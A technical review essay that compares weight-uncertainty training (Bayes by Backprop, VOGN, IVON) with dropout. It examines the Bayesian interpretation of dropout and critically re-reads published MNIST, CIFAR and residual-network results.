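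A single estimate can be far off, and even negative, so $\beta_2$ has to be very close to one. Shen and colleagues recommend values such as 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps, and found that training could become unstable at 0.9999. The last term of line 4 also prevents $h+\delta$ from falling below half its previous value in one step. Without this term, a large negative estimate could push $h+\delta$ below zero, and line 7 would then take the square root of a negative number.

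Three quantities determine the noise in line 7:

- $\lambda$ is the effective number of training images. Raising it above $N$ gives the data more influence and makes the distribution narrower, as in a cold posterior. Shen and colleagues warn that too small a value can make training unstable, while too large a value leaves almost no noise and little benefit.
- $h$ is the estimated curvature of the average loss along the weight, so it reflects how much the predictions suffer when that weight changes.
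- $\delta$ is the weight decay, and it also stands in for the prior. It corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(\lambda\delta)$, which means that changing $\lambda$ while keeping $\delta$ fixed changes the prior as well.

With $\lambda = 50{,}000$, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to $\delta = 0.002$. The weight from the earlier examples has a $\sigma$ of 0.05, which requires $h + \delta = 0.008$, so its estimated curvature $h$ is 0.006. If the curvature fell to zero, $\sigma$ would return to the prior's 0.1, and if it rose to 0.1, $\sigma$ would shrink to 0.014.

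With the earlier draw of $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the slope sums to 0.5 over 100 images, an average of 0.005, and line 2 gives $\hat h = 0.005 \times 0.06/0.0025 = 0.12$. This is twenty times the current $h$, but with $\beta_2 = 0.99999$ it raises $h$ by only about 0.02%. If this is the first step, line 6 divides a gradient of 0.0052 by 0.008 and gets 0.65 before applying the learning rate. With a curvature of 0.1, the same gradient would give only 0.051.

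Shen and colleagues also tried other curvature estimates in the same algorithm, using a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Their estimate gave 92.6% accuracy and VOGN's squared gradients gave 92.4%, but the latter needed 645 MB of memory instead of 363 MB. Squaring the average gradient, as Adam does, used no extra memory but reached only 88.8%. A poor curvature estimate can evidently reduce accuracy, but this test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the noise and how much from the step size, since $h$ controls both.

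Neither VOGN nor IVON needs local reparameterisation or flipout. When several processors share a minibatch, each can draw its own weights, and averaging their gradients reduces the noise. The two algorithms differ more in how well they work with batch normalisation. Osawa and colleagues used it in VOGN without special treatment, adding no noise to the normalisation parameters. Shen and colleagues found that IVON did not combine well with it but did not establish why.

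## Is dropout itself a form of weight uncertainty?

Dropout and weight-uncertainty training are closely related, because switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. In 2015, two groups used this fact to argue that dropout training was already a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Later work found gaps in both arguments, but the methods share much of their mathematics, which affects what a comparison between them can show.

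### From a mask on units to a distribution over weights

Suppose a hidden unit feeds three units in the next layer through weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. If dropout silences the unit, all three contributions vanish. They would vanish just the same if the unit stayed on and its three weights became zero. Let $h$ be the outputs of a layer, $z$ the random mask and $M$ the matrix of trained weights, with one row for each unit's outgoing weights. Then

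$$(h \odot z)\,M = h\,\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(z)\,M\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ multiplies each row of $M$ by its unit's mask number. The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a random weight matrix. Each row of that matrix equals the trained row with probability $p$ and a row of zeros with probability $1-p$. Gal and Ghahramani took this two-point distribution as the approximate posterior $q(w)$ and put it into the variational objective.

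The first part of the objective, the expected data loss, becomes an average over masks. Dropout's fresh mask for each image gives an unbiased estimate of that average. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the KL penalty is approximately a constant plus $p/2s^2$ times the sum of the squared trained weights $m$. This is the weight-decay part of the mean-field Gaussian penalty, multiplied by $p$ because each row is present only that fraction of the time. Dividing everything by the number of training images $N$ gives, for classification,

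$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \widehat W_i) + \lambda\sum m^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{2Ns^2},$$

where $\widehat W_i$ is the masked network for image $i$. Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay already minimises this loss. With 50,000 images, $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, the matching weight decay is $\lambda = 0.0005$. Choosing $\lambda$ on a validation set therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Gal concluded that any network trained with dropout is already a Bayesian neural network, and that Monte Carlo dropout is its posterior averaging.

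### What the derivation needs

The result holds only under several conditions, and ordinary uses of dropout often break at least one of them:

- Every layer of weights needs dropout on its inputs. Many convolutional networks use dropout only in their last, fully connected layers. Gal treats such a network as a fixed transformation of the images followed by a small Bayesian network.
- The formula for the KL penalty is an approximation. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it requires many hidden units, and each of the two points has to be a very narrow Gaussian.
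- The prior has to be Gaussian, with a width that matches the weight decay in each layer.
- The user has to choose the dropout rate separately, because this objective does not set it. Gal recommends a grid search on validation data to get well-calibrated uncertainty.
- Predictions have to come from Monte Carlo dropout instead of the usual single pass.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, extended the argument to convolutional layers by writing the convolution as a matrix product of input patches and filters. The resulting method applies dropout after every convolution, before pooling. They found that the usual rescaled network predicted poorly in this setting, whereas Monte Carlo dropout improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

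However, the mask contains a separate random number for each filter at each patch, so a filter's output may be kept at one patch and dropped at an identical one. As with local reparameterisation, the noise acts on the filters' outputs and corresponds only loosely to a distribution over the filters themselves.

### Gaussian dropout and learned rates

Gaussian dropout replaces the on–off mask with random numbers that have mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = (1-p)/p$ gives the same variance as standard dropout, so $\alpha$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.8$ and 1 when $p = 0.5$. Multiplying a weight $\mu$ by such a number gives

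$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \alpha\mu^2).$$

This is a Gaussian distribution over the weight, as in Bayes by Backprop, except that the noise grows in proportion to the weight. The example weight above, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, has the same noise that Gaussian dropout would give it at $p = 0.8$.

Kingma and colleagues distinguished two versions. In type A, all of a unit's outgoing weights share one random number. In type B, each weight has independent noise. The input to any one unit in the next layer has the same variance in both versions, but type A disturbs many units in that layer together.

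To interpret Gaussian dropout as variational training, Kingma and colleagues needed a prior for which the KL penalty doesn't depend on $\mu$. Otherwise the objective would contain a form of weight decay that plain dropout lacks. They showed that only the log-uniform prior, with density proportional to $1/|w|$, has this property. Every order of magnitude is equally likely under this prior, so the penalty depends only on $\alpha$ and effectively limits how many significant digits each weight can store.

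This penalty allows $\alpha$ to be learned during training, for each layer, unit or weight. Kingma and colleagues called the method variational dropout. Raising $\alpha$ adds noise, which lowers the penalty but usually increases the data loss. An increase from 0.25 to 1 lowers the penalty by about 0.7 nats per weight, whatever the weight's size. Kingma and colleagues capped $\alpha$ at 1 because larger values made the gradients very noisy and training got stuck. The learned dropout rates were much lower in small networks than in large ones, which makes sense because a small network has less capacity to spare. Dividing the KL penalty by three also helped prevent underfitting.

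### Removing weights that are mostly noise

In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) removed the cap on $\alpha$ and learned a separate value for each weight. A large $\alpha$ makes the gradients noisy. If $w = \mu(1+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon)$, the derivative of $w$ with respect to $\mu$ is $1+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 10 when $\alpha = 100$. They therefore trained $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as separate parameters, with $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, so that the derivative is always 1.

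Sparse variational dropout gives each weight its own $\alpha$, so $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\alpha\mu^2)$ can represent any Gaussian whose mean is not zero. Bayes by Backprop also uses two parameters per weight and the same family of distributions, so the two methods differ mainly in their priors.

That difference matters most for weights the network doesn't need. Under a Gaussian prior, such a weight ends up with noise as wide as the prior. Under the log-uniform prior, the penalty keeps falling as $\alpha$ grows, though raising $\alpha$ from 1 to infinity lowers it by only about another 0.4 nats. A large weight with a huge $\alpha$ would ruin the predictions, so training shrinks $\mu$ until the absolute noise, $\alpha\mu^2$, also approaches zero. The noise is then very large relative to the weight's mean, but the weight is too small to affect the output.

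Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero when $\ln\alpha$ exceeds 3, or equivalently when $\alpha$ is above 20 and the dropout rate is above 95%. This removes weights with $|\mu|/\sigma$ below 0.22, a much more cautious threshold than the 0.83 Graves used when removing weights by the same ratio.

On CIFAR-10, a network with 13 convolutional layers had an error of 7.3% with standard dropout. Sparse variational dropout reached the same error with 48 times fewer weights. But Molchanov and colleagues started from a network already trained with standard dropout and weight decay, so this result does not show that their method could have replaced dropout. When they started from random weights, the method removed many weights before training had made them useful, and the network underfitted. The same pressure to remove weights led the method to remove all of them when the training labels were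 random.

### Problems with the prior and the divergence

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found that the Bayesian reading of variational dropout fails because of its prior. The log-uniform density gives equal mass to every tenfold range, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1, and there are infinitely many such ranges approaching zero. Its total mass is therefore infinite, which makes it an improper prior rather than a probability distribution. An improper prior can still be usable if combining it with data gives a posterior with a finite total, but they proved that this generally fails for neural networks. Setting one weight to zero normally leaves the training labels with some positive probability, so the likelihood stays above a positive number in a small region around zero. The prior has infinite mass in that region, so the posterior's total is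 infinite too.

Cutting off the prior at very small and very large values doesn't solve the problem. In an example with one weight and a single observation, the posterior mean could approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two limits moved outwards. When the limits widened symmetrically on the log scale, which is roughly what happens when a computer stores numbers more precisely, the mean went to infinity.

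Variational dropout therefore has no proper posterior to approximate. Its training objective remains usable, since the penalty increases with $\mu^2/\sigma^2$. Hron and colleagues suggested reading the method as a penalised form of ordinary training. It may regularise well, but its uncertainty estimates lose their usual Bayesian meaning. On this reading, dividing the penalty by three is also legitimate, because the penalty's strength is a setting to tune. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) instead replaces the log-uniform prior with a proper two-level prior, which makes the KL penalty finite.

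Standard dropout uses a proper Gaussian prior, but the KL divergence between its approximate posterior and that prior is undefined. The posterior puts all its probability on a few exact values, and a continuous prior gives any exact value a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by using very narrow Gaussians in place of exact points, and Gal also proposed a prior restricted to a finite set of values.

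Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective, after subtracting a constant that grows without limit. They called the result the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of the existing dropout objective, so training doesn't have to change. But the objective no longer gives a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, and optimising it may favour priors only because they suit the approximation. Hron and colleagues suggested that this is why dropout users have to choose the prior's settings on validation data.

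### Noise that doesn't shrink with more data

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. The example weight has $\sigma = 0.05$ and a prior standard deviation of 0.1. By the curvature rule above, the data contribute 300 to $1/\sigma^2$ and the prior contributes 100. With twice as much similar data, the total rises from 400 to 700 and $\sigma$ falls to 0.038. Gaussian dropout at the same rate would leave $\sigma$ at 0.05 unless the mean changed.

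*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states as a lemma that duplicating the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The average loss is the same however many copies there are, so training has the same solution, and the user has fixed the dropout rate in advance. Under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, weight decay should fall as $N$ grows, which would change the trained weights somewhat but not the noise relative to each weight. In experiments, *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) likewise found that the amount of training data did not affect the uncertainty estimate, so the user had to adjust the rate to match.

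Gal had pointed out that fixed noise in the weights doesn't imply fixed uncertainty in the predictions. Later layers can amplify or suppress the noise, and training determines by how much. This is correct and explains why Monte Carlo dropout can be more uncertain about some images than others. But it doesn't answer the duplication argument, because the same trained weights and dropout rate also give the same predictions.

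A more direct repair is to learn the dropout rate by gradient descent, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does. On a simple synthetic problem, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the model's uncertainty about its predictions fell too. But the noise relative to each weight fell by at most half, whereas the standard deviation of a single well-determined weight should shrink about 32-fold with a thousand times more data. The comparison is rough because networks contain many poorly determined weights, but learning the rate seems to be only a partial repair.

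*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) avoids the objection by treating random masking as a fixed part of how the model makes predictions and putting a Gaussian prior on the trained weights. The mask noise therefore need not shrink with more data. This gives a coherent account of dropout as a regulariser, but the spread of predictions across random passes no longer measures uncertainty about the weights.

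In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) objected more broadly. On test problems with a known exact answer, Monte Carlo dropout assigned zero probability to the true model. Gal and Ghahramani had emphasised that their approximate posterior had many separate peaks, unlike a single Gaussian, but Le Folgoc and colleagues attribute these peaks to the design of dropout, not to the true posterior.

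Researchers still use the Bayesian reading despite these objections. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) describes each mask as a posterior sample. It also likens dropout to the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the training data, but acknowledges important limitations of that comparison. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) cites Gal and Ghahramani for its use of Monte Carlo dropout in a convolutional network. A grid search found the best accuracy at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the final network used 12.5%. This rate also determined the spread of the network's predictions, and a rate chosen for accuracy may not give the best uncertainty estimates.

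*Rate-In* (2024) departs further from the original derivation by adjusting dropout rates at prediction time. On synthetic data, this gave narrower and more stable uncertainty intervals than a constant rate of 10%. If changing the noise after training improves the estimates, the original dropout distribution was probably not a good posterior.

### What a comparison with dropout tests

Dropout and weight-uncertainty training both minimise an average loss over randomly disturbed networks. They differ in how they choose and penalise the disturbance:

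| Method | Noise drawn for | Size of the noise | How it is set | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dropout | Each unit | In proportion to the weight | Validation | Weight decay, if used; KL penalty only implicit |
| Gaussian dropout | Each unit or weight | In proportion to the weight | Validation | As for standard dropout |
| Variational dropout | Each unit or weight | In proportion to the weight, with $\alpha \leq 1$ | Training | Explicit KL penalty, log-uniform prior |
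| Sparse variational dropout | Each weight | Free for each weight | Training | Explicit KL penalty, log-uniform prior |
| Bayes by Backprop | Each weight | Free for each weight | Training | Explicit KL penalty, proper prior |

Bayes by Backprop differs from standard dropout in every column, so if it does better, the cause could be the independent noise, the learned variances or the prior. Comparing a fixed $\alpha$ with a learned $\alpha$ is cleaner, because the noise can otherwise have the same form. A tie between Bayes by Backprop and dropout shows only that two ways of adding noise regularised about equally well in that network, with those settings. It does not show that Bayesian inference in general is as good as dropout, since mean-field training is a rough approximation to it and dropout also has a partial Bayesian interpretation.

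If only the weight-uncertainty network averages its predictions over several random passes, averaging alone may explain a lower NLL. A fair test of the learned distribution would give Monte Carlo dropout the same number of passes and tune its dropout rate on the same validation score.

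## Where does the claim of equal regularisation come from?

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* introduced the claim in 2015, based on one experiment with handwritten digits that used networks without convolutions. In the same year, Gal and Ghahramani applied the Bayesian approach to convolutional networks, but used dropout as the approximate posterior. Shridhar and colleagues put Gaussian weights into convolutional networks in 2018 and reported that the networks no longer needed dropout. The evidence for convolutional networks is much weaker than the evidence from the digit experiment.

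### Fully connected networks on MNIST

Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units each. They chose not to use convolutions, distorted copies of the images or pretraining. They trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, used the other 10,000 to choose settings, and measured the error on the separate 10,000 test images.

They compared four methods. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is frequentist training with no added regulariser, and the second method adds dropout to it. The other two are versions of Bayes by Backprop with different priors. One prior is a single Gaussian. The other is a scale mixture of a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one, both centred on zero, which expects most weights to be tiny but leaves room for some large ones. The test errors, in per cent, were:

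| Method | 400 units | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

Bayes by Backprop matches dropout only with the mixture prior. With the Gaussian prior, it did no better than plain SGD at 400 units and somewhat worse at the larger sizes. In the largest network it misclassified 204 test images, against 188 for SGD and 136 for dropout. So learning a distribution for every weight was not enough to regularise these networks.

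The test error with the Gaussian prior also rose with network size. This could mean overfitting, but it could equally mean underfitting, because a wider network has more weights for the KL penalty to constrain. Training errors would help to distinguish the two, but Blundell and colleagues reported only test errors.

With the mixture prior, the two methods have very similar test errors. Each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points, so they differ by 15 images at 400 units, one at 800 and four at 1,200. On a new test set of the same size, chance alone would typically shift an error count of about 135 by around 12 images. Blundell and colleagues called their result "comparable to that of dropout, perhaps slightly better". "Comparable" is fair, but "slightly better" needs more evidence than a single figure per network with no measure of how much results vary between runs.

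The choice of stopping point affected the error more than the choice between Bayes by Backprop and dropout. For the table, Blundell and colleagues picked networks with a low validation cost during training. For a later test, they took a 1,200-unit network from the end of training, and its error was 1.24% rather than 1.32%. That is a difference of eight images, twice the difference between the two methods at that size.

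Tuning may also have favoured Bayes by Backprop. Every method had the same three candidate learning rates, but Bayes by Backprop also had four options for the number of weight samples to average and three for each of the mixture prior's three settings, giving up to 324 combinations in total. Blundell and colleagues list no alternative dropout rates. Trying more combinations on the same validation images makes a good score more likely by chance, although this effect is limited with 10,000 images.

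The learning curves for the 1,200-unit networks are better evidence that Bayes by Backprop curbs overfitting. SGD reached a low test error fastest and then overfitted. Dropout and Bayes by Backprop needed more passes through the data than SGD, but about the same number as each other. After 600 passes, Bayes by Backprop had the lower error of the two.

Blundell and colleagues also deleted weights in order of $|\mu|/\sigma$, the ratio Graves had used. The error stayed at 1.24% with three-quarters of the weights gone, and rose only to 1.29% with 95% gone (120,000 of 2.4 million left) and 1.39% with 98% gone. Training had evidently let most of the weights stay noisy, as the description-length argument predicts. They did not run the same test on a dropout network, so it is unclear whether this is an advantage over dropout.

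### Attempts to repeat the MNIST result

Several groups of students at Cambridge have repeated the experiment, in write-ups with the same title as the original, and their rankings disagree:

- In one *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* replication, the mixture prior beat dropout with 800 units, at 1.37% against 1.60%, and lost narrowly with 1,200, at 1.48% against 1.43%.
- A *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* replication with Monte Carlo dropout had Bayes by Backprop in last place. With 1,200 units its error was 2.35%, against 1.92% for SGD and 1.85% for Monte Carlo dropout.
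- In a *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* replication that tried both priors, accuracy with 1,200 units was 98.48% for dropout, 98.50% for the mixture prior and 98.51% for the Gaussian prior.
- Liu, Murray and Persky, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2021), reported better accuracy and better calibration than either standard or Monte Carlo dropout.

The Gaussian prior may not always perform poorly. It tied with the mixture prior in the replication that tried both at 1,200 units. In the replication that used it at 400 units, its error was 1.61%, well below SGD's 2.15%. The prior's width or some other setting could explain its poor result in the original experiment.

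MNIST also leaves little room for any regulariser to stand out. *BayesDLL* (2023), which introduces a software library for Bayesian training, compares ordinary training, variational training, Monte Carlo dropout and two other Bayesian methods on this dataset. Every error in the main comparison lies between 2.25% and 2.74%. The dropout was mild (a default rate of 0.1), but the narrow range suggests that methods can easily tie on MNIST.

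### Dropout after every convolution

Gal and Ghahramani thought Gaussian posteriors were the wrong choice for convolutional networks because they add many parameters "without increasing model capacity by much". They instead used dropout, which adds none, as the approximate posterior. They did not test whether Gaussian weights would regularise a convolutional network better or worse.

On CIFAR-10 they tested LeNet, a small convolutional design from 1998, enlarged to 192 filters in each convolutional layer. They trained one version without dropout, one with dropout only after the fully connected layers, which was the usual practice, and one with dropout after every layer of weights. The dropout rate was 0.5 wherever dropout was used, and all versions shared the same learning rate and weight decay.

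The network with dropout everywhere did very badly with the standard prediction method, a single pass with rescaled weights. Averaging 50 random passes through the same trained network gave the lowest test error of all. Training was identical in the two cases, so the whole improvement came from the prediction method. Anyone who puts dropout among the convolutions and then predicts with a single pass may therefore underestimate how well dropout works.

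They also took published networks that already used dropout and changed only the prediction step, this time with 100 passes. The test errors on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Network | Standard prediction | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 10.43 | 10.27 ± 0.05 |
| Deeply Supervised Network | 9.37 | 9.32 ± 0.02 |
| Deeply Supervised Network, augmented data | 7.95 | 7.71 ± 0.09 |

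The improvements are consistent but small, between 5 and 24 test images out of 10,000. Data augmentation lowered the Deeply Supervised Network's error by 1.42 points, about six times the largest gain from Monte Carlo dropout. The ± figures are standard deviations over five repeats. Since the standard predictions have no such figure, the repeats probably used new random masks rather than newly trained networks, whose results would vary more.

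On ImageNet, Gal and Ghahramani saw no improvement with the same models. They suspected that such a large data set already provides enough regularisation. If that is right, a tie between dropout and any other regulariser on ImageNet would be weaker evidence than a tie on CIFAR.

### Gaussian weights in place of dropout

Shridhar and colleagues repeated the warning that Gaussian posteriors are computationally demanding, but still tried them. They also rejected the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, mistakenly claiming that Gal and Ghahramani placed no prior on the weights. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation includes a Gaussian prior.

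Their main evidence on overfitting comes from CIFAR-100 and a version of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They trained it with ordinary frequentist training and zero, one or three layers of dropout, and with Bayes by Backprop using 25 or 100 samples of the weights. The last column gives the gap between their two accuracies:

| AlexNet on CIFAR-100 | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
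|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83% | 38% | 45 points |
| One dropout layer | 72% | 40% | 32 points |
| Three dropout layers | 39% | 38% | 1 point |
| Bayesian, 25 samples | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| Bayesian, 100 samples | 48% | 37% | 11 points |

Shridhar and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian network performs equivalently to the one with three dropout layers. Its validation accuracy is similar, at 37% against 38%, but its train–test gap is 11 or 17 times as large. With 25 samples, the gap is slightly closer to that of the network with one dropout layer than to that of the network with three.

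A bigger problem is that validation accuracy hardly changes from row to row. The network without dropout has a gap of 45 points and still classifies new images slightly better than either Bayesian network. With 10,000 validation images, the choice of images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point, so a one-point difference means little. But Bayesian training lowered training accuracy by 29 to 35 points, and there is no sign that it improved predictions on new images.

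The network with three dropout layers gave a similar result, and its tiny gap resembles that of network B in the earlier example. The network with one dropout layer had the best validation accuracy, 40%, with a gap of 32 points. A researcher ranking the five networks by gap alone would have placed it fourth.

The training accuracies may also not be comparable across rows. A dropout network usually scores lower on the training images while dropout is active than with all its units present. If Shridhar and colleagues recorded training accuracy during the updates, part of the one-point gap would disappear if it were measured with dropout turned off. Weight noise would similarly lower the Bayesian figures.

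The Bayesian networks also took far more computation. According to Shridhar and colleagues, training one takes 2n times as long as training a frequentist network, where n is the number of samples. By that formula, 25 samples take 50 times as long and 100 samples take 200 times as long. The additional samples narrowed the gap from 17 points to 11, but validation accuracy stayed at 37%.

### Accuracy against ordinary training

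Shridhar and colleagues also compared Bayesian and frequentist versions of several networks on three data sets. Shridhar, Llopart Maurin and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, added VGG, a deeper design, here with 13 convolutional layers. Each cell gives the Bayesian validation accuracy first and the frequentist one second, in per cent:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
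|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98 / 98 | 69 / 68 | 31 / 33 |
| AlexNet | 99 / 99 | 73 / 73 | 36 / 38 |
| VGG | 99 / 99 | 86 / 85 | 45 / 48 |

(AlexNet's Bayesian accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 36% here and 37% in the comparison with dropout.)

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bayesian and frequentist training score within a point of each other. On CIFAR-100, the Bayesian version is two or three points behind in all three networks. Regularisation should help most there, with so few training images per class, so this gap counts against the claim of equal regularisation. The architecture listings contain no dropout layers, and the frequentist networks may well have been trained without dropout. If so, matching them would show only that weight uncertainty does no harm, which is a much weaker claim than that it regularises as well as dropout.

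Another version of the paper by Shridhar and colleagues has quite different numbers, from another set of runs:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Conv3FC | 90 / 89 | 77 / 66 | 34 / 41 | 48 / 49 |
| AlexNet | 90 / 88 | 66 / 67 | 32 / 35 | 39 / 48 |
| LeNet-5 | 89 / 89 | 55 / 59 | 26 / 30 | 44 / 43 |

The 3Conv3FC network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with 500 labelled training images per class. In this version, the same method in the same network gains 11 points on CIFAR-10 and loses seven on CIFAR-100. Frequentist AlexNet reaches 67% on CIFAR-10 here and 73% in the other runs. The MNIST accuracies are also low, at around 90%, while the plain fully connected networks of Blundell and colleagues exceeded 98%, so something in the training was probably not working well.

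Shridhar and colleagues attributed the pattern to data set size, saying that Bayesian networks did as well or better on small data sets and worse on CIFAR-100, which they called larger. But CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many per class. The explanation also fails for AlexNet on STL-10, a much smaller data set, where the Bayesian version scored nine points lower.

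### The 83% result

The only direct comparison with dropout on CIFAR-10 strongly favours dropout. Shridhar and colleagues listed 69% accuracy for their Bayesian LeNet-5 and 83% for a LeNet trained with Gal and Ghahramani's dropout method, but added that they could not reproduce the 83%. Gal and Ghahramani had plotted this network's error without giving a number, so Shridhar and colleagues presumably read the 83% from the graph.

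The two networks share a name but differ greatly in size. LeNet-5 has 6 filters in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second, while Gal and Ghahramani's network has 192 in each. With five-by-five filters, the second layer has 2,400 weights in the small network and 921,600 in the large one. The 14-point difference is therefore weak evidence about how dropout compares with Gaussian weights. Network size may also explain why the reproduction failed, if Shridhar and colleagues used their own LeNet-5 for it.

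### How far the design can support the claim

Accuracy was low throughout. AlexNet classified 73% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while Krizhevsky's baseline network reached 82% without augmented data and Network in Network almost 90%. One likely cause is AlexNet's first layer, which applies filters of 11 by 11 pixels and moves them four pixels at a time. This suits large photographs, but a CIFAR image has only 32 by 32 pixels. With the listed padding, the layer reduces it to an 8 by 8 grid, so fine detail is lost before the second layer. When the architecture limits accuracy this severely, different regularisers can easily reach similar accuracy.

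Shridhar and colleagues reported whole percentages without error bars. A one-point lead for Bayesian VGG on CIFAR-10 could come from rounding, the random starting weights or the order of the images. The deficits on CIFAR-100 are harder to dismiss because they appear in every network, but repeated runs would still be needed to establish their size.

Several settings also differed between the two sides:

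- The listed settings for the Bayesian networks include an L2 penalty, or weight decay, of 0.0005, while those for the frequentist networks include none. The KL penalty with a Gaussian prior already contains weight decay, so the Bayesian networks apparently had it twice and the baseline not at all. Some of the smaller train–test gap could come from this extra penalty.
- The baseline at first used Xavier initialisation, which draws smaller starting weights for layers with more connections so that signals keep a steady size. For uniformity with the Bayesian networks, Shridhar and colleagues replaced it with draws from a standard Gaussian. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this makes the starting weights about 50 times larger.
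- The position of the three dropout layers is on record (after the first, fourth and sixth layers), but no dropout rate is, nor any search for a good one.

The effect of the altered initialisation is hard to judge. Shridhar and colleagues noted that frequentist networks converge faster with Xavier initialisation. However, the baselines with Xavier initialisation had lower final accuracy, such as 67% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, so other settings must have changed as well. The Bayesian networks were initialised differently, with a variance setting of −10, presumably a logarithm.

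The dropout baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. Training accuracy fell from 72% with one dropout layer to 39% with three, which suggests that the noise was too strong for this network. A lower dropout rate might have kept the 40% validation accuracy or improved on it. Some of the dropout was also in the convolutional part of the network, where Gal and Ghahramani had found that single-pass prediction works badly. Averaging predictions over several random passes might have raised accuracy.

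Slow training can also look like regularisation. All image-classification runs lasted 100 passes through the data, and the Bayesian networks began with much lower validation accuracy than the frequentist ones. A network that learns more slowly has less opportunity to memorise its training images before the run ends, as with early stopping. Blundell and colleagues trained their networks for 600 passes, which makes their learning curves more convincing on this point.

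### Halving the filters

Shridhar and colleagues also trained a Bayesian AlexNet with half as many filters in each layer, to offset having two parameters per weight. Validation accuracy rose from 73% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and from 36% to 38% on CIFAR-100. The six-point gain on CIFAR-10 is larger than any difference between Bayesian and frequentist training in the LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG comparison. Larger differences appear only in the other set of runs, whose MNIST scores are suspiciously low.

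Halving the number of filters leaves a quarter of the weights in most layers, because each filter spans all the channels of the layer before it, and those are halved too. In the listed architecture, the total number of weights falls from about 2.2 million to 0.55 million. Even with a mean and a variance for each weight, the smaller Bayesian network has only half as many parameters as the full frequentist one.

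Shridhar and colleagues offered one explanation, that the smaller network overfits less, citing its lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy on CIFAR-100. If they are right, the full-size Bayesian network was still overfitting so badly that shrinking it gained six points on CIFAR-10. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight uncertainty had replaced dropout as a regulariser. Their comparison does not include a frequentist AlexNet with half the filters, which might have gained just as much.

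## How do the two methods compare on residual networks?

Neither weight-uncertainty training nor dropout is consistently more accurate in tests on residual networks, a common design for image classification. Bayes by Backprop and closely related methods have ranged from slightly ahead of dropout to almost seven points of accuracy behind it. VOGN and IVON beat dropout by half a point to two points, but those results come from the groups that developed them. Dropout itself adds so little accuracy to these networks that a method can match it without helping much.

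A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction to that input. This makes networks with a hundred or more layers practical to train. The number in a name like ResNet-20 is the number of layers. Wide residual networks have fewer layers but more channels in each. The version in most comparisons, WRN-28-10, has 28 layers, ten times the usual number of channels and about 36.5 million weights.

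### How much dropout gains

Dropout greatly reduced test error in early convolutional networks. Srivastava and colleagues' network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, had a test error of 15.60% on CIFAR-10 without dropout. Dropout in the fully connected layers lowered the error to 14.32%, and dropout in every layer lowered it to 12.61%. On CIFAR-100, the same changes lowered the error from 43.48% to 41.26% and then to 37.20%.

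Residual networks gain much less from dropout. Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced the wide design in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) and tried dropout between the convolutions of each block. Dropout lowered the error of WRN-28-10 from 4.00% to 3.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 18.85% on CIFAR-100.

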